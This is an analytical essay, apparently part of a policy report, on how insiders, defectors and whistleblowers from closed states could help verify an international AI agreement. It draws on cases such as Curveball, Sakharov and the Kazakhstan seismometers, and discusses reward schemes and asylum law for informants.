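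### Hussein Kamel and the site at Natanz

Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's germ-weapons programme and was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan on 7 August 1995. By then UN inspectors had been investigating the programme for four years, and the Iraqi government had admitted in July that it had produced germ agents. The inspectors had noticed, among other things, that Iraq had imported about 39 tons of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need.

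Kamel's departure helped the inspectors more. Iraqi officials assumed that he would tell the inspectors everything, so they admitted that they had filled bombs and missile warheads with germ agents. They also led the inspectors to crates of documents on a chicken farm, which they blamed Kamel for hiding. A defector can therefore be useful before anyone has questioned him, because his government has to guess what he will say. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and the regime killed him within days.

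The exposure of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz is harder to classify. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site there. International inspectors visited in February 2003 and later found nuclear work that Iran should have declared. Building the plant in secret may not have been a violation, because the rules Iran then followed did not require it to declare a plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material.

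The group says its own network inside Iran found the Natanz site. Some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence supplied the information, and American officials say they already knew about the site. If a foreign service used the exiles to publish what its satellites or spies had found, the case is weak evidence about whether Iranian insiders report. The inspectors did not need to settle where the information came from, because they could visit the site. Trusting the group without a visit would have been unwise. In 2015 it announced another secret site, under Tehran, and outside analysts found its photograph of a supposed blast door on the website of a company that sells safes.

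### Leaks from China

Some Chinese secrets have come out much faster. In April 2003 the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases of SARS, a deadly new lung disease. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, wrote to two television stations that one military hospital alone had about 60. Neither broadcast his letter, but foreign journalists obtained it. Less than three weeks later, with the World Health Organization also pressing for the truth, the party dismissed the minister and the city's mayor, and Beijing's official count rose from 37 to 339.

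In November 2019 the *New York Times* published extracts from 403 pages of internal documents about the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The *Times* described its source only as a member of the Chinese political establishment. That month a group of international news organisations published a second set of documents, which included instructions for running the camps. Researchers had already found many of the camps in satellite pictures and government tenders, and former detainees had described them. The leaked documents added proof of who had given the orders. China called the reports fabrications, and the policy did not visibly change because of them.

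The company i-Soon hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 of its files on the code-sharing site GitHub, including contracts, price lists and employees' complaints about pay. Nobody has publicly established whether the source was an employee, a rival firm or a foreign service. A year later American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers.

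The leak most relevant to an AI treaty concerns the Chinese company Huawei. In July 2025 a self-described employee claimed on GitHub that a team there had passed off other companies' models as versions of Huawei's Pangu. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) summarises the account. The team allegedly took models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and trained one of them on bad data to hide where it came from. According to the account, another team was meanwhile struggling to train large models from scratch on Huawei's own chips. Huawei denied copying but acknowledged using open-source code.

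Nobody outside has confirmed who wrote the account, but outsiders could test part of it. A research group called HonestAGI had compared the published models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the internal numbers of one Pangu model and those of Alibaba's Qwen, where similar models usually score below 0.7. This does not show what any manager knew, but it gave outsiders a reason to take the author seriously without having to trust him. The comparison was possible only because both companies had published their models, and a state would not publish a covert one.

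None of these Chinese leaks exposed a secret weapons programme. Hundreds of hospital staff could see SARS patients and thousands of officials ran the camps, whereas a covert training run would probably have far fewer witnesses.

### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped to build germ-weapons laboratories on trucks, and that an accident at one had killed 12 people. The Americans gave him the codename Curveball. The Germans sent them nearly a hundred reports but gave American interrogators almost no access to him.

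In 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's germ-weapons programme was active and larger than before the 1991 war. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, emphasised the mobile laboratories when he argued for war at the United Nations. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no credible evidence that the laboratories had existed. Curveball had lost his job at the site years before some of the events he described. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the claim had rested essentially on him alone. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made up the story to bring down Saddam.

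A senior CIA officer says a German official warned him in late 2002 that Curveball might be inventing things, but the agency's leaders say the warning never reached them. Satellite pictures showed a wall blocking the route the trucks supposedly took, and some analysts decided the Iraqis had built it to deceive them. UN inspectors visited the site days after Powell's speech and found nothing to support the story, but the war began the next month.

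Curveball's situation would tempt many people to lie. An asylum seeker needs his hosts to believe he matters, and a dramatic story can bring money, a flat and permission to stay. An exile may also want a foreign army to remove the government he fled. In an open state, a reporter could have called his former colleagues and learned within a week that he had left the job, but nobody could safely make those calls in Iraq. His information was valuable because Iraq was so secretive, and his lies were hard to expose for the same reason.

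Governments can plant false informants too. Leitenberg describes how the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was still secretly developing germ weapons after President Nixon had ended the programme in 1969. Other American officials found out and stopped the operation in 1971. After interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the operation did not cause the Soviet violation. It was still a serious risk to take shortly before signing a treaty on the same weapons.

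### What counts as corroboration

A second source can corroborate an informant's report only if it is independent. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a building hides a laboratory. An exile then describes the laboratory, and they judge such a report five times as likely if the laboratory exists as if it does not. The chance rises to about 36 per cent. An independent report of the same quality would raise it to about 74 per cent. If the second informant merely heard the story from the first, the chance should stay at about 36 per cent, but analysts who don't know this will raise it to about 74 per cent anyway.

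American analysts believed they had other sources for the mobile laboratories. Military intelligence had already labelled one of these sources a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and Powell used it. Keeping informants anonymous makes it easier to overestimate the number of independent sources, because agencies that hide their sources from each other may not notice that two reports come from the same person. A verifier that accepts anonymous tips about AI projects would need a way to tell whether two tips come from the same source.

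An informant should also make claims that could prove false, and analysts have to count the false ones against him. Curveball failed such a test over the wall. An informant reporting a hidden data centre might give its address, the size of its power supply and the date the chips arrived. Inspectors could compare these with electricity and customs records before visiting.

Analysts also need direct access to the informant and enough technical knowledge to question him. Alibek was telling the truth about much of the Soviet programme, but an American scientist dismissed his account of combining two viruses as "sheer fantasy". Officials began to accept his main revelations only after a veteran of the old American germ-weapons programme joined the questioning. Another defector, Serguei Popov, had been in the United States for eight years before intelligence officials debriefed him. Kamel told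 UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, and later searches largely confirmed this. American officials preparing for war cited his defection as evidence of Iraqi deceit but omitted his statement that the weapons had been destroyed. They believed Curveball more readily because he confirmed what they already thought.

Even honest informants make mistakes. Alibek's memoir dates the Western protest to the end of 1989, about five months too early. American agencies also thought he exaggerated how much germ agent the Soviet Union could produce, but Americans who later visited a plant in Kazakhstan were astonished by its capacity.

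### When closed states leak

| Secret | Time hidden | First outside audience | Condition of the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons, after the treaty took effect | 14 years | British intelligence | Losing control of Eastern Europe |
| Novichok | About 20 years | Readers of a Moscow newspaper | Soviet Union had collapsed |
| Iraq's revived germ-weapons programme | 12 years | UN inspectors | Defeated in war and under sanctions |
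| Natanz | About 2 years | Reporters in Washington | Stable |
| Beijing's SARS cases | Weeks | Foreign reporters | Stable |

Disclosure of each of the three weapons programmes at the top of the table came late and from a regime in trouble. Pasechnik and Kamel also had to leave their countries to speak. When a government weakens, more people can travel, they fear it less, and its officials have more reason to consider leaving. An AI agreement might have to work for decades against a government with none of these problems.

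Strong regimes have sometimes lost military secrets too. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, gave the British and Americans details of Soviet missiles in 1961 and 1962, when the Soviet Union was near the height of its power. The Soviet government executed him in 1963. There may be many more cases like his, because intelligence services rarely reveal a spy who is still useful. The well-known cases therefore probably understate how often secrets leak from closed states.

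Like the famous leaks in democracies, these cases leave out the secrets that nobody revealed, so they cannot give a reporting rate. Perhaps hundreds or thousands of Soviet scientists understood that they were making illegal weapons, but nobody has a reliable count. Most of what historians know comes from the supposedly civilian half of the programme. The Ministry of Defence ran the other half, which Zilinskas considers larger and more important. When he wrote in 2016, none of the officers and officials who had operated it had publicly told the truth.

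## Scientists who object from inside authoritarian states

An insider who objects to a secret programme can also try to persuade the people in charge to stop it. This is usually less dangerous than telling a foreigner, and if it works there may be no violation left to report. The best evidence on what such objections can achieve comes from the Soviet Union, where leading physicists argued with their rulers about nuclear weapons on and off for three decades.

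### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, distinguished between leaving an organisation that is going wrong (exit) and trying to change it by complaining (voice). For a dissatisfied customer, leaving is usually easy, while complaining takes time and effort. For a Soviet weapons scientist it was closer to the reverse, since he could lose his family by defecting but might lose only a promotion by complaining to his boss. Telling a treaty verifier is also a kind of voice, but the verifier is outside the organisation, and in a closed state that can make the complaint a crime.

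Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that limits on exit can encourage people to speak up. If so, China's travel restrictions might lead its AI researchers to argue more with their superiors. But Brito Vieira (2020) argues in *The Great Wall of Silence* that Hirschman's model of exit and voice neglects silence. An engineer who can neither leave nor complain safely will probably keep quiet.

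Elite scientists are better placed to object than an ordinary engineer. A government can replace one engineer among hundreds, but it may have nobody else who can design a hydrogen bomb. Elite scientists also meet decision-makers. The political scientist Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, says that respect for Soviet scientists gave them privileged access to the country's leaders, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups. Scientists can also present an objection as loyal advice by saying that a weapon won't work or that the country can manage without it.

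### Andrei Sakharov

Sakharov, the physicist often called the father of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, began his campaign against nuclear testing with an official assignment. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb programme, asked him for an article attacking a new American "clean bomb" that would leave less fallout. According to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov calculated that even a clean one-megaton explosion would release enough radioactive carbon to kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years, a result that applied equally to Soviet bombs.

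In September 1958 Sakharov asked Kurchatov to help postpone the next Soviet tests. His proposals, listed on a page of his memoirs reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), included redesigning the devices so that the military could deploy them untested, and replacing some tests with computer calculations. Sakharov was still building nuclear weapons, and he was advising the state on how to keep its arsenal without testing it. Kurchatov flew to Yalta to persuade Nikita Khrushchev, who refused. Sakharov heard that Kurchatov never regained Khrushchev's trust. If so, even loyal advice could damage a scientist's standing with the leadership.

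The Soviet Union did stop testing late that year. When Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting in July 1961 that tests would resume, Sakharov was the only person there who openly objected. Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, according to sakharov.space. Sakharov then went back to work and led the development of the most powerful bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October. The next year he tried desperately but failed to stop a test he considered technically pointless.

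Sakharov had more success in 1963, when the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. AIP credits him with helping to convince the Soviet leadership to accept an American proposal for a limited ban. *Dear Mr. Krushchev* describes how Adamskii and other physicists at the same weapons laboratory, worried about fallout, also urged the government to support such a ban. The scientists probably made agreement easier, but it is unclear whether Khrushchev ever read Adamskii's proposal, and after the Cuban missile crisis he had other reasons to want a treaty.

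In 1967 Sakharov privately urged the leadership to accept limits on missile defences and asked for permission to discuss the subject in the press. They refused. The following year he let an essay on peace and intellectual freedom circulate without permission, and it appeared abroad. That July the authorities declared him politically unreliable and removed him from secret work. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the government banished him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, for nearly seven years.

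Soviet leaders listened to Sakharov while he was designing weapons but stopped once he addressed the public. He published arguments and kept the weapons secrets he knew, unlike Mirzayanov and Jiang Yanyong, who took hidden facts to the press. An American official could not have learned from anything Sakharov published whether the Soviet Union was keeping its agreements.

### Advice on missile defence

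Other physicists kept their access by staying quieter. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had worked on powerful lasers and reviewed similar Soviet ideas for the government. Roald Sagdeev ran the Academy's space research institute. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall that Sagdeev led studies that advised against copying SDI and recommended cheaper ways to defeat an American system, such as decoys.

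The government did not take this advice at first. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* traces what happened through the papers of a Communist Party defence adviser. A commission under Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. But the defence industry wanted two huge research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, and the leadership approved them in July 1985. The scientists' reports may even have helped the industry, because they called for more research.

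By 1987 the leadership had changed course. It cancelled weapons experiments on a spacecraft in Skif, its space-laser programme, and work on the next spacecraft stopped that September. Podvig attributes the change mainly to arms control talks, which gave leaders an alternative to a build-up, and to growing confidence in cheap countermeasures. The physicists had recommended such countermeasures years earlier, but their advice had little effect until politicians found it useful.

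Sakharov took part in this debate too. In February 1987, two months after his release, he discussed SDI in his Moscow flat with Frank von Hippel and Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists. The KGB recorded them with a hidden microphone, and its head sent Gorbachev a transcript, according to Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages about the balance of forces. Three days after the conversation, Sakharov told a public forum that the government should stop making missile cuts depend on a deal over SDI, an argument he published in *Of Arms and Reforms*. Gorbachev soon offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Others had been giving Gorbachev the same advice in private, so it is hard to tell how much Sakharov influenced him. The recording also shows how risky it would have been to tell the two visitors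 a secret.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The physicists' most useful contribution to verification was a set of instruments. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and its officials suggested that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small explosions at its main test site in Kazakhstan. Velikhov wanted a credible outsider to check.

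Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American campaign group the Natural Resources Defense Council, similarly proposed monitoring stations near both countries' test sites. He presented the idea at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, and within days the council and the Soviet Academy signed an agreement. His team reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment but learned that they had no permission to travel to the area around the Soviet test site. Cochran (2026), in *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History*, says he and Velikhov solved this by signing a memorandum that called recording nuclear tests "not necessary" to the project. The Americans then set up their first instruments about 180 kilometres from the test site.

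Hardliners in the Politburo, the country's top decision-making body, strongly opposed letting foreigners in. Gorbachev suggested dropping the project, and Velikhov replied that the Americans were already there. Von Hippel and Kurokawa got this story from Velikhov, and it flatters him, but Cochran also recalls that Velikhov went ahead without all the permissions he needed.

The first recordings showed earthquakes and no nuclear tests. A treaty verifier could hardly agree to leave tests unrecorded, because the host could then ask it to switch off the instruments at the crucial moment. That concession mattered less during a halt in testing, as long as the instruments stayed on. The recordings impressed Congress more than the White House. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also held back, but Congress did not force a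 halt until 1992.

This was very different from the independent monitoring that Rotblat wanted scientists' organisations to do. The Academy was a state institution, and Velikhov was an adviser to the country's leader. He could arrange the visit because of that position, and nobody had to betray a secret.

### How much influence the scientists had

Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, concludes from Russian archives and interviews that international networks of scientists and campaigners were at times crucial in moderating Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), he argues that the networks became less effective after 1989, although the country was freer and they could campaign more openly. A physicist who had once needed to convince few people besides the general secretary now had to win over many more.

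Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, doubt that ideas had so much independent influence. They argue that the Soviet economy was in deeper trouble than most scholars had realised, and that new ideas gained ground largely because the country could no longer afford its old policies. On this view, Gorbachev would have looked for a way out of the arms race no matter who advised him.

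The two accounts answer somewhat different questions. Economic decline can explain why Gorbachev wanted to cut back, but not why American seismologists were in Kazakhstan in July 1986, when much of the Politburo opposed the visit. It happened because Velikhov and his foreign friends had the nerve to push for it, and because Gorbachev, unlike Khrushchev in 1961, was willing to listen. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right about why Gorbachev listened, scientists will have less influence on a government that thinks it is winning.

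### Chinese scientists

Evangelista asks whether Chinese scientists have the access that Soviet physicists had, and leaves the question open. He sees two important differences. China's economy has been growing relative to America's, while the Soviet economy was declining, and contacts between Chinese and American scientists are so common that a meeting about arms control is no longer special.

Chinese bomb designers had access to the leadership in the 1980s, but they used it to ask for more tests. In 1986 Deng Jiaxian, who was dying of cancer, and Yu Min warned that the superpowers might soon agree to a test ban because their own weapons were already advanced, and urged China to finish its essential tests first. China held its last announced test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two months later, though it has not ratified it. The designers' advice probably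 made the ban easier for the military to accept, as Sakharov had hoped his 1958 proposals would. Chinese weapons scientists had also met American colleagues regularly since 1988, but there is little public evidence that they pressed for the treaty. In explaining why China signed, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston gives more weight to the government's concern for its international image.

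Leading Chinese AI scientists have spoken publicly about catastrophic risks from AI. In May 2023, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024, he and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Western researchers in Beijing to propose "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That September, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for research into verification methods that might eventually let states check each other's declarations of large training runs.

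The government appears comfortable with these statements. Three months after the Beijing statement, Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter praising his work. China was also among some 30 countries and organisations that backed the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026, and in Shenzhen that November, Xi called for human control of AI. The scientists may well believe what they sign, and they may have helped shape the official position. But their statements are weak evidence that they could oppose the state, because the statements mostly match its position.

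Yao and Zhang went further in October 2025, when they signed an international call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Chinese government has not adopted that policy, and a month before the call, Alibaba's chief executive had named superintelligence as his company's goal. But the call was addressed to the whole world and contained no accusations against any Chinese project.

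Scientists who objected openly have fared worse. The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi, whom foreign journalists called China's Sakharov, criticised one-party rule, and the Communist Party expelled him in 1987. In 1989 he wrote an open letter asking Deng Xiaoping to free political prisoners. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, he took refuge in the American embassy, and he left the country in 1990. In Hirschman's terms, he turned to exit when voice was no longer possible. No public record shows a leading Chinese AI scientist opposing a particular military or secret AI project, though private objections would not appear in one.

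### What a rival can learn

Sakharov knew in July 1961 that Soviet tests would resume. He bravely objected, but only people who already knew about the plan heard him. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American government found out through intelligence channels, apparently only shortly before Moscow announced the resumption on 30 August.

Rival states may also be unable to see when an objection succeeds. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that China has a covert AI project, and that China does have one, but a senior scientist persuades Xi to cancel it. China now has no covert project, but the rival doesn't know this and still has reason to put the chance at 15 per cent. It may start its own covert project as insurance. The scientist could tell an American colleague that the project is over, but a scientist whose government had told him to lie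 might say the same thing.

Exchanges that the government permits can give a rival government evidence to check. In 1987 Velikhov took Cochran and three members of Congress to a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American officials said, correctly, that the radar broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country. Some also feared that it could direct a defence against incoming missiles. The visitors measured the spacing of its receivers and worked out that the radar's wavelength was too long for that. Two years later the Soviet government admitted the violation and began to demolish the radar.

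Both Trump administrations have accused China of small nuclear tests, and von Hippel and colleagues call the seismic evidence ambiguous. Similar measurements from instruments closer to the Chinese site could make it clearer. Under an AI agreement, American and Chinese scientists might jointly measure the power use of a few large data centres, which would give them practice and a reason to keep talking.

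But visitors see only what their hosts choose to show them. In 1989 Velikhov took an American group to a laser site in Kazakhstan that the Pentagon had described as part of a secret Soviet SDI. They correctly found only weak lasers there, but the visit could not have revealed Skif. In July 1986, when the American seismologists were unpacking their instruments in Kazakhstan, the Soviet germ-weapons programme had an anthrax factory about 400 kilometres away at Stepnogorsk.

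## Asylum, rewards and protection for people who report

A worker at Stepnogorsk could have told the American seismologists about the anthrax factory, but they could not pay him, get him out of the country or protect his family. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had tried to plan for such a person in their draft UN Charter. It offered rewards to informants and asylum to them and their families, and its ban on punishment covered indirect penalties, such as ending the career of an informant's brother.

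According to Rotblat, Szilard suggested in 1961 that the accused government should pay the informant $1 million tax-free, or about $11 million today. The informant would have to return the money if the information proved wrong. This would make the violator pay, but a government that hides bombs is unlikely to reward the person who exposed it. A falsely accused government would have to pay its accuser and then try to recover the money. Rotblat, who feared false reports, thought rewards might sometimes help but preferred to rely on people's sense of duty.

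### Paying for reports

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends copying the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The SEC pays awards only when original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the company pays, so a $50 million payment would bring them $5 million to $15 million. The yearly total varies a lot. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records awards of more than $255 million to 47 people, while its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records just over $60 million to 48.

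All this money comes from penalties that offenders have paid. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses, but received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money. Under a treaty, whistleblowers could normally receive nothing. If inspectors found a hidden data centre, other states might demand more monitoring or impose sanctions, but neither would produce a fine from which to pay the whistleblower.

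The parties could instead pay into a fund in advance and base awards on the importance of the violation. Governments already reward some informants with public money. Since 2017, South Korea has offered up to 1 billion won, then about $860,000, to North Korean defectors who bring valuable secrets.

The SEC's experience partly supports Rotblat's worry about false or trivial reports. Two people submitted about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips it received in the 2025 financial year. The SEC can discard a bad tip without offending a foreign government, but a verifier that acted on one might cause a diplomatic crisis.

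Paying only after confirmation would discourage liars. Suppose the award is $1 million, and inspectors confirm 60 per cent of true reports but only 1 per cent of invented ones, by accident. An honest insider would receive $600,000 on average and a liar $10,000. Curveball, by contrast, could hope for benefits from his story long before anyone checked it.

But if the accused state can block inspections, the share of true reports that inspectors confirm might fall from 60 to 10 per cent, and an honest insider's expected reward would fall with it. An independent panel could approve part of the award on other evidence, such as satellite pictures and electricity records, so that a state could not cancel the reward by blocking inspections.

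In a closed state, the larger problem for the insider is using the money safely. The SEC does receive tips from China, which was among its top five foreign sources in 2025, but those tips were about financial markets, and some may have come from foreigners living there. An engineer in Hangzhou who reported a secret training run could not safely spend $1 million from abroad, and a prosecutor could use the payment as evidence that she worked for a foreign organisation. The verifier could keep the money in a foreign account, but she would have to leave China to spend it.

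The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers whistleblowers "incentives" without specifying payment. They say states could add money, but warn that this may look like paying citizens to defect on their own countries.

### Would she count as a refugee?

Suppose the Hangzhou engineer is at a conference in Vienna when she learns that police have searched her flat, and she asks Austria for asylum. To qualify as a refugee under the 1951 Refugee Convention, she must be outside her country and have a well-founded fear of persecution because of her race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion.

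She is outside China, and the sentences China imposes for giving secrets to foreigners make her fear easy to believe. She would find it harder to show that she faces punishment for a reason that refugee law covers. *Nexus to civil or political status*, a textbook chapter on refugee law, explains that a claim fails if the danger has no link to one of the listed grounds, however wrongful that danger is. UNHCR's *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* (2019), the UN refugee agency's guide for officials, says that people fleeing prosecution for an ordinary crime are not normally refugees. China would describe the engineer as an ordinary criminal, much as the United States describes Snowden.

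Her best answer would probably be that China is punishing her for a political opinion. Dorf (2013), in *When Should Whistle-Blowers Be Entitled to Asylum?*, prefers this argument to the claim that whistleblowers form a social group, because what they share is something they did. He cites American appeals court cases in which people qualified for asylum after officials persecuted them for exposing corruption. The National Whistleblower Center quotes one of these cases, *Grava v. INS*, in which the judges held that whistleblowing can express a political opinion even if the whistleblower has no political theory.

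This argument may apply less easily to an undeclared training run than to corruption. A corrupt official usually breaks his own country's law, but the run may be government policy. Dorf accepts that prosecuting someone for revealing classified information is not persecution in itself. He also points out that if the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had fled Soviet charges of revealing secrets about the prison camps, nobody would have doubted that he was a refugee. So the engineer's case might depend on whether an Austrian official saw the violation as a grave danger or a technical breach.

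Human Rights Watch's *Countries Should Consider Snowden's Asylum Claim Fairly* (2013) suggests that Snowden could base a claim partly on the lack of any reliable defence for whistleblowers in American secrecy law. She could make a similar argument, since Chinese law has no public-interest defence either.

A reward could weaken a whistleblower's asylum claim, because an official might conclude that she had acted for money rather than out of conviction. Her own work could also disqualify her, because the Refugee Convention excludes people when there are serious reasons to think they have committed crimes against humanity. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might extend that category to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. This might deter some researchers, but it could also deny refugee status to the insiders who know most. The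 SEC treats guilty informants more sensibly. In 2025 it reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, but it still paid them.

### Visas for defectors

A government that wants an informant can avoid the refugee test by passing a special law. Scher and colleagues cite two American examples, and the Congressional Record's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003) contains a third that never took effect.

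| Measure | Whom it would admit | Limit | Did they have to reveal secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA Act of 1949 | People whose entry serves national security or intelligence work | 100 a year, including close relatives | Not formally |
| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 | Former Soviet scientists with weapons or other high-technology expertise | 750 | No |
| Iraqi scientists bill of 2003 | Weapons scientists with critical information | 500, plus relatives | Yes |

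The 1992 act helped people who could already leave because the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Iraqi bill comes closest to what a verifier would need. It would have covered scientists' spouses, parents and married children, and its criteria included whether a scientist might talk to UN inspectors. But until they became permanent residents, the scientists would have had to give up most of their rights to contest deportation, and courts could not have reviewed the Attorney General's decisions about whom to admit. The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2003, two days after the inspectors left Iraq. The House sent it to a subcommittee in May, the last action that LegiList records.

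Article X of the draft AI treaty would require its parties to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, give them safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their journey. Scher and colleagues think states may need to amend or supplement the Refugee Convention so that people who report AI violations clearly qualify for protection.

The clause does not specify which country has to take the engineer, so each might wait for another to offer. It also does little about existing travel controls. The draft counts restricting a whistleblower's movement as retaliation, but a state that already holds the passports of all its AI researchers is not singling anyone out for retaliation. The drafters could close this gap by limiting general travel bans on people who work in AI.

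### Asylum from a rival

Snowden's case shows why the choice of host matters. He was stuck at a Moscow airport in the summer of 2013 after the United States cancelled his passport. Venezuela and Bolivia both offered him asylum, though Dorf noted that they might have done so partly to annoy Washington. Russia took him in that August and made him a citizen in 2022, although it imprisons people who reveal its own secrets.

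Russia gave up little by sheltering Snowden and gained a critic who embarrassed the United States. Snowden says he took no secret documents there, and nobody has publicly proved otherwise, but living in Moscow has made it easier for American officials to question his motives. Beijing could similarly dismiss a Chinese engineer living in Virginia as an American agent.

A treaty could reduce this problem by sending whistleblowers to a third country. A small neutral state would be a more credible host than China or the United States, though either could threaten its trade. The treaty would have to protect the host from such pressure as well as protect the whistleblowers.

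### UN promises in Rwanda and Iraq

In January 1994 an informant known as Jean-Pierre told the UN commander in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, that militias were arming themselves and listing Tutsis to kill. According to *Incentivizing and Protecting Informants Prior to Mass Atrocities Such as Genocide* (Jensen, 2006), he asked the UN in return to change his savings into dollars and to give him and his family passports to a friendly Western country. UN headquarters replied that it could not take part in "covert" activities, and told Dallaire to pass the information to the Rwandan authorities. Jean-Pierre had disappeared by the end of January, before the genocide began in April, and Dallaire never learned what had happened to him.

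Historians have since questioned parts of Jean-Pierre's story, and giving him a passport might not have changed what governments did. But his request was small, and the UN had no procedure for granting it. Jensen proposes a permanent UN programme with hotlines, rewards and protection for informants, but accepts that it would achieve little unless governments were willing to act on the information.

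Eight years later, in November 2002, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* gave the UN much stronger powers. It let weapons inspectors interview any Iraqi in private, inside or outside Iraq, and help interviewees travel abroad with their families. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, saw the need for this but doubted that it would work if Iraq refused to let people leave, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war.

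Some American officials wanted inspectors to take scientists out of Iraq even against their will. Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists* that Blix replied that his team would abduct nobody and was not "serving as a defection agency". Forcing scientists to leave might also have endangered any relatives who stayed behind. By January, Iraq had effectively ruled out interviews abroad, according to *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003).

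Private interviews inside Iraq went only a little better. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) reports that Blix's inspectors held 14 of the 54 they requested. The separate nuclear inspectors interviewed 17 people, but the Iraq Inquiry notes that only two agreed to talk alone and without a tape recorder. A tape would have let the others prove to their government that they had revealed nothing. The nuclear inspectors settled the terms for interviews abroad shortly before they had to leave Iraq, too late to hold any.

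An Iraqi scientist told reporters that while his government minder was out of the room for three minutes, an inspector suggested he could leave Iraq by taking his diabetic wife abroad for treatment. He refused and compared the inspectors to the mafia, according to Dawn. He may have been sincerely offended, but he also had good reason to denounce the offer publicly before anyone could suspect him of considering it.

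American officials saw Iraqi scientists' refusal to be interviewed privately by U.N. inspectors as a sign of guilt. Al Bawaba's *Iraqi scientists refuse private interviews with U.N. inspectors* reports that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said Saddam had ordered the killing of any scientist who cooperated, along with the scientist's family. Wolfowitz was arguing for war, and the claim is hard to check, but Hussein Kamel's death gave scientists reason to be afraid. After the invasion, investigators found no active programme that the scientists could have revealed. Verifiers should therefore be careful about treating a refusal to talk as evidence of a violation, since people with nothing to report may be just as afraid.

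### Treaties that forbid reprisals

Some treaties include provisions meant to protect informants from their own governments, though nuclear inspection agreements do not. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people rights to environmental information, a say in decisions and access to courts. Its parties, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, must ensure that nobody is penalized, persecuted or harassed for using these rights.

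In 2021 the parties created a rapid-response rapporteur, an independent official who can take up urgent cases. Michel Forst became the first in 2022. He can write to governments, use diplomatic contacts and publicise a case, but he cannot order anyone's release. Some of his best-known criticism has concerned Britain's treatment of climate protesters, and the British press could report that criticism freely.

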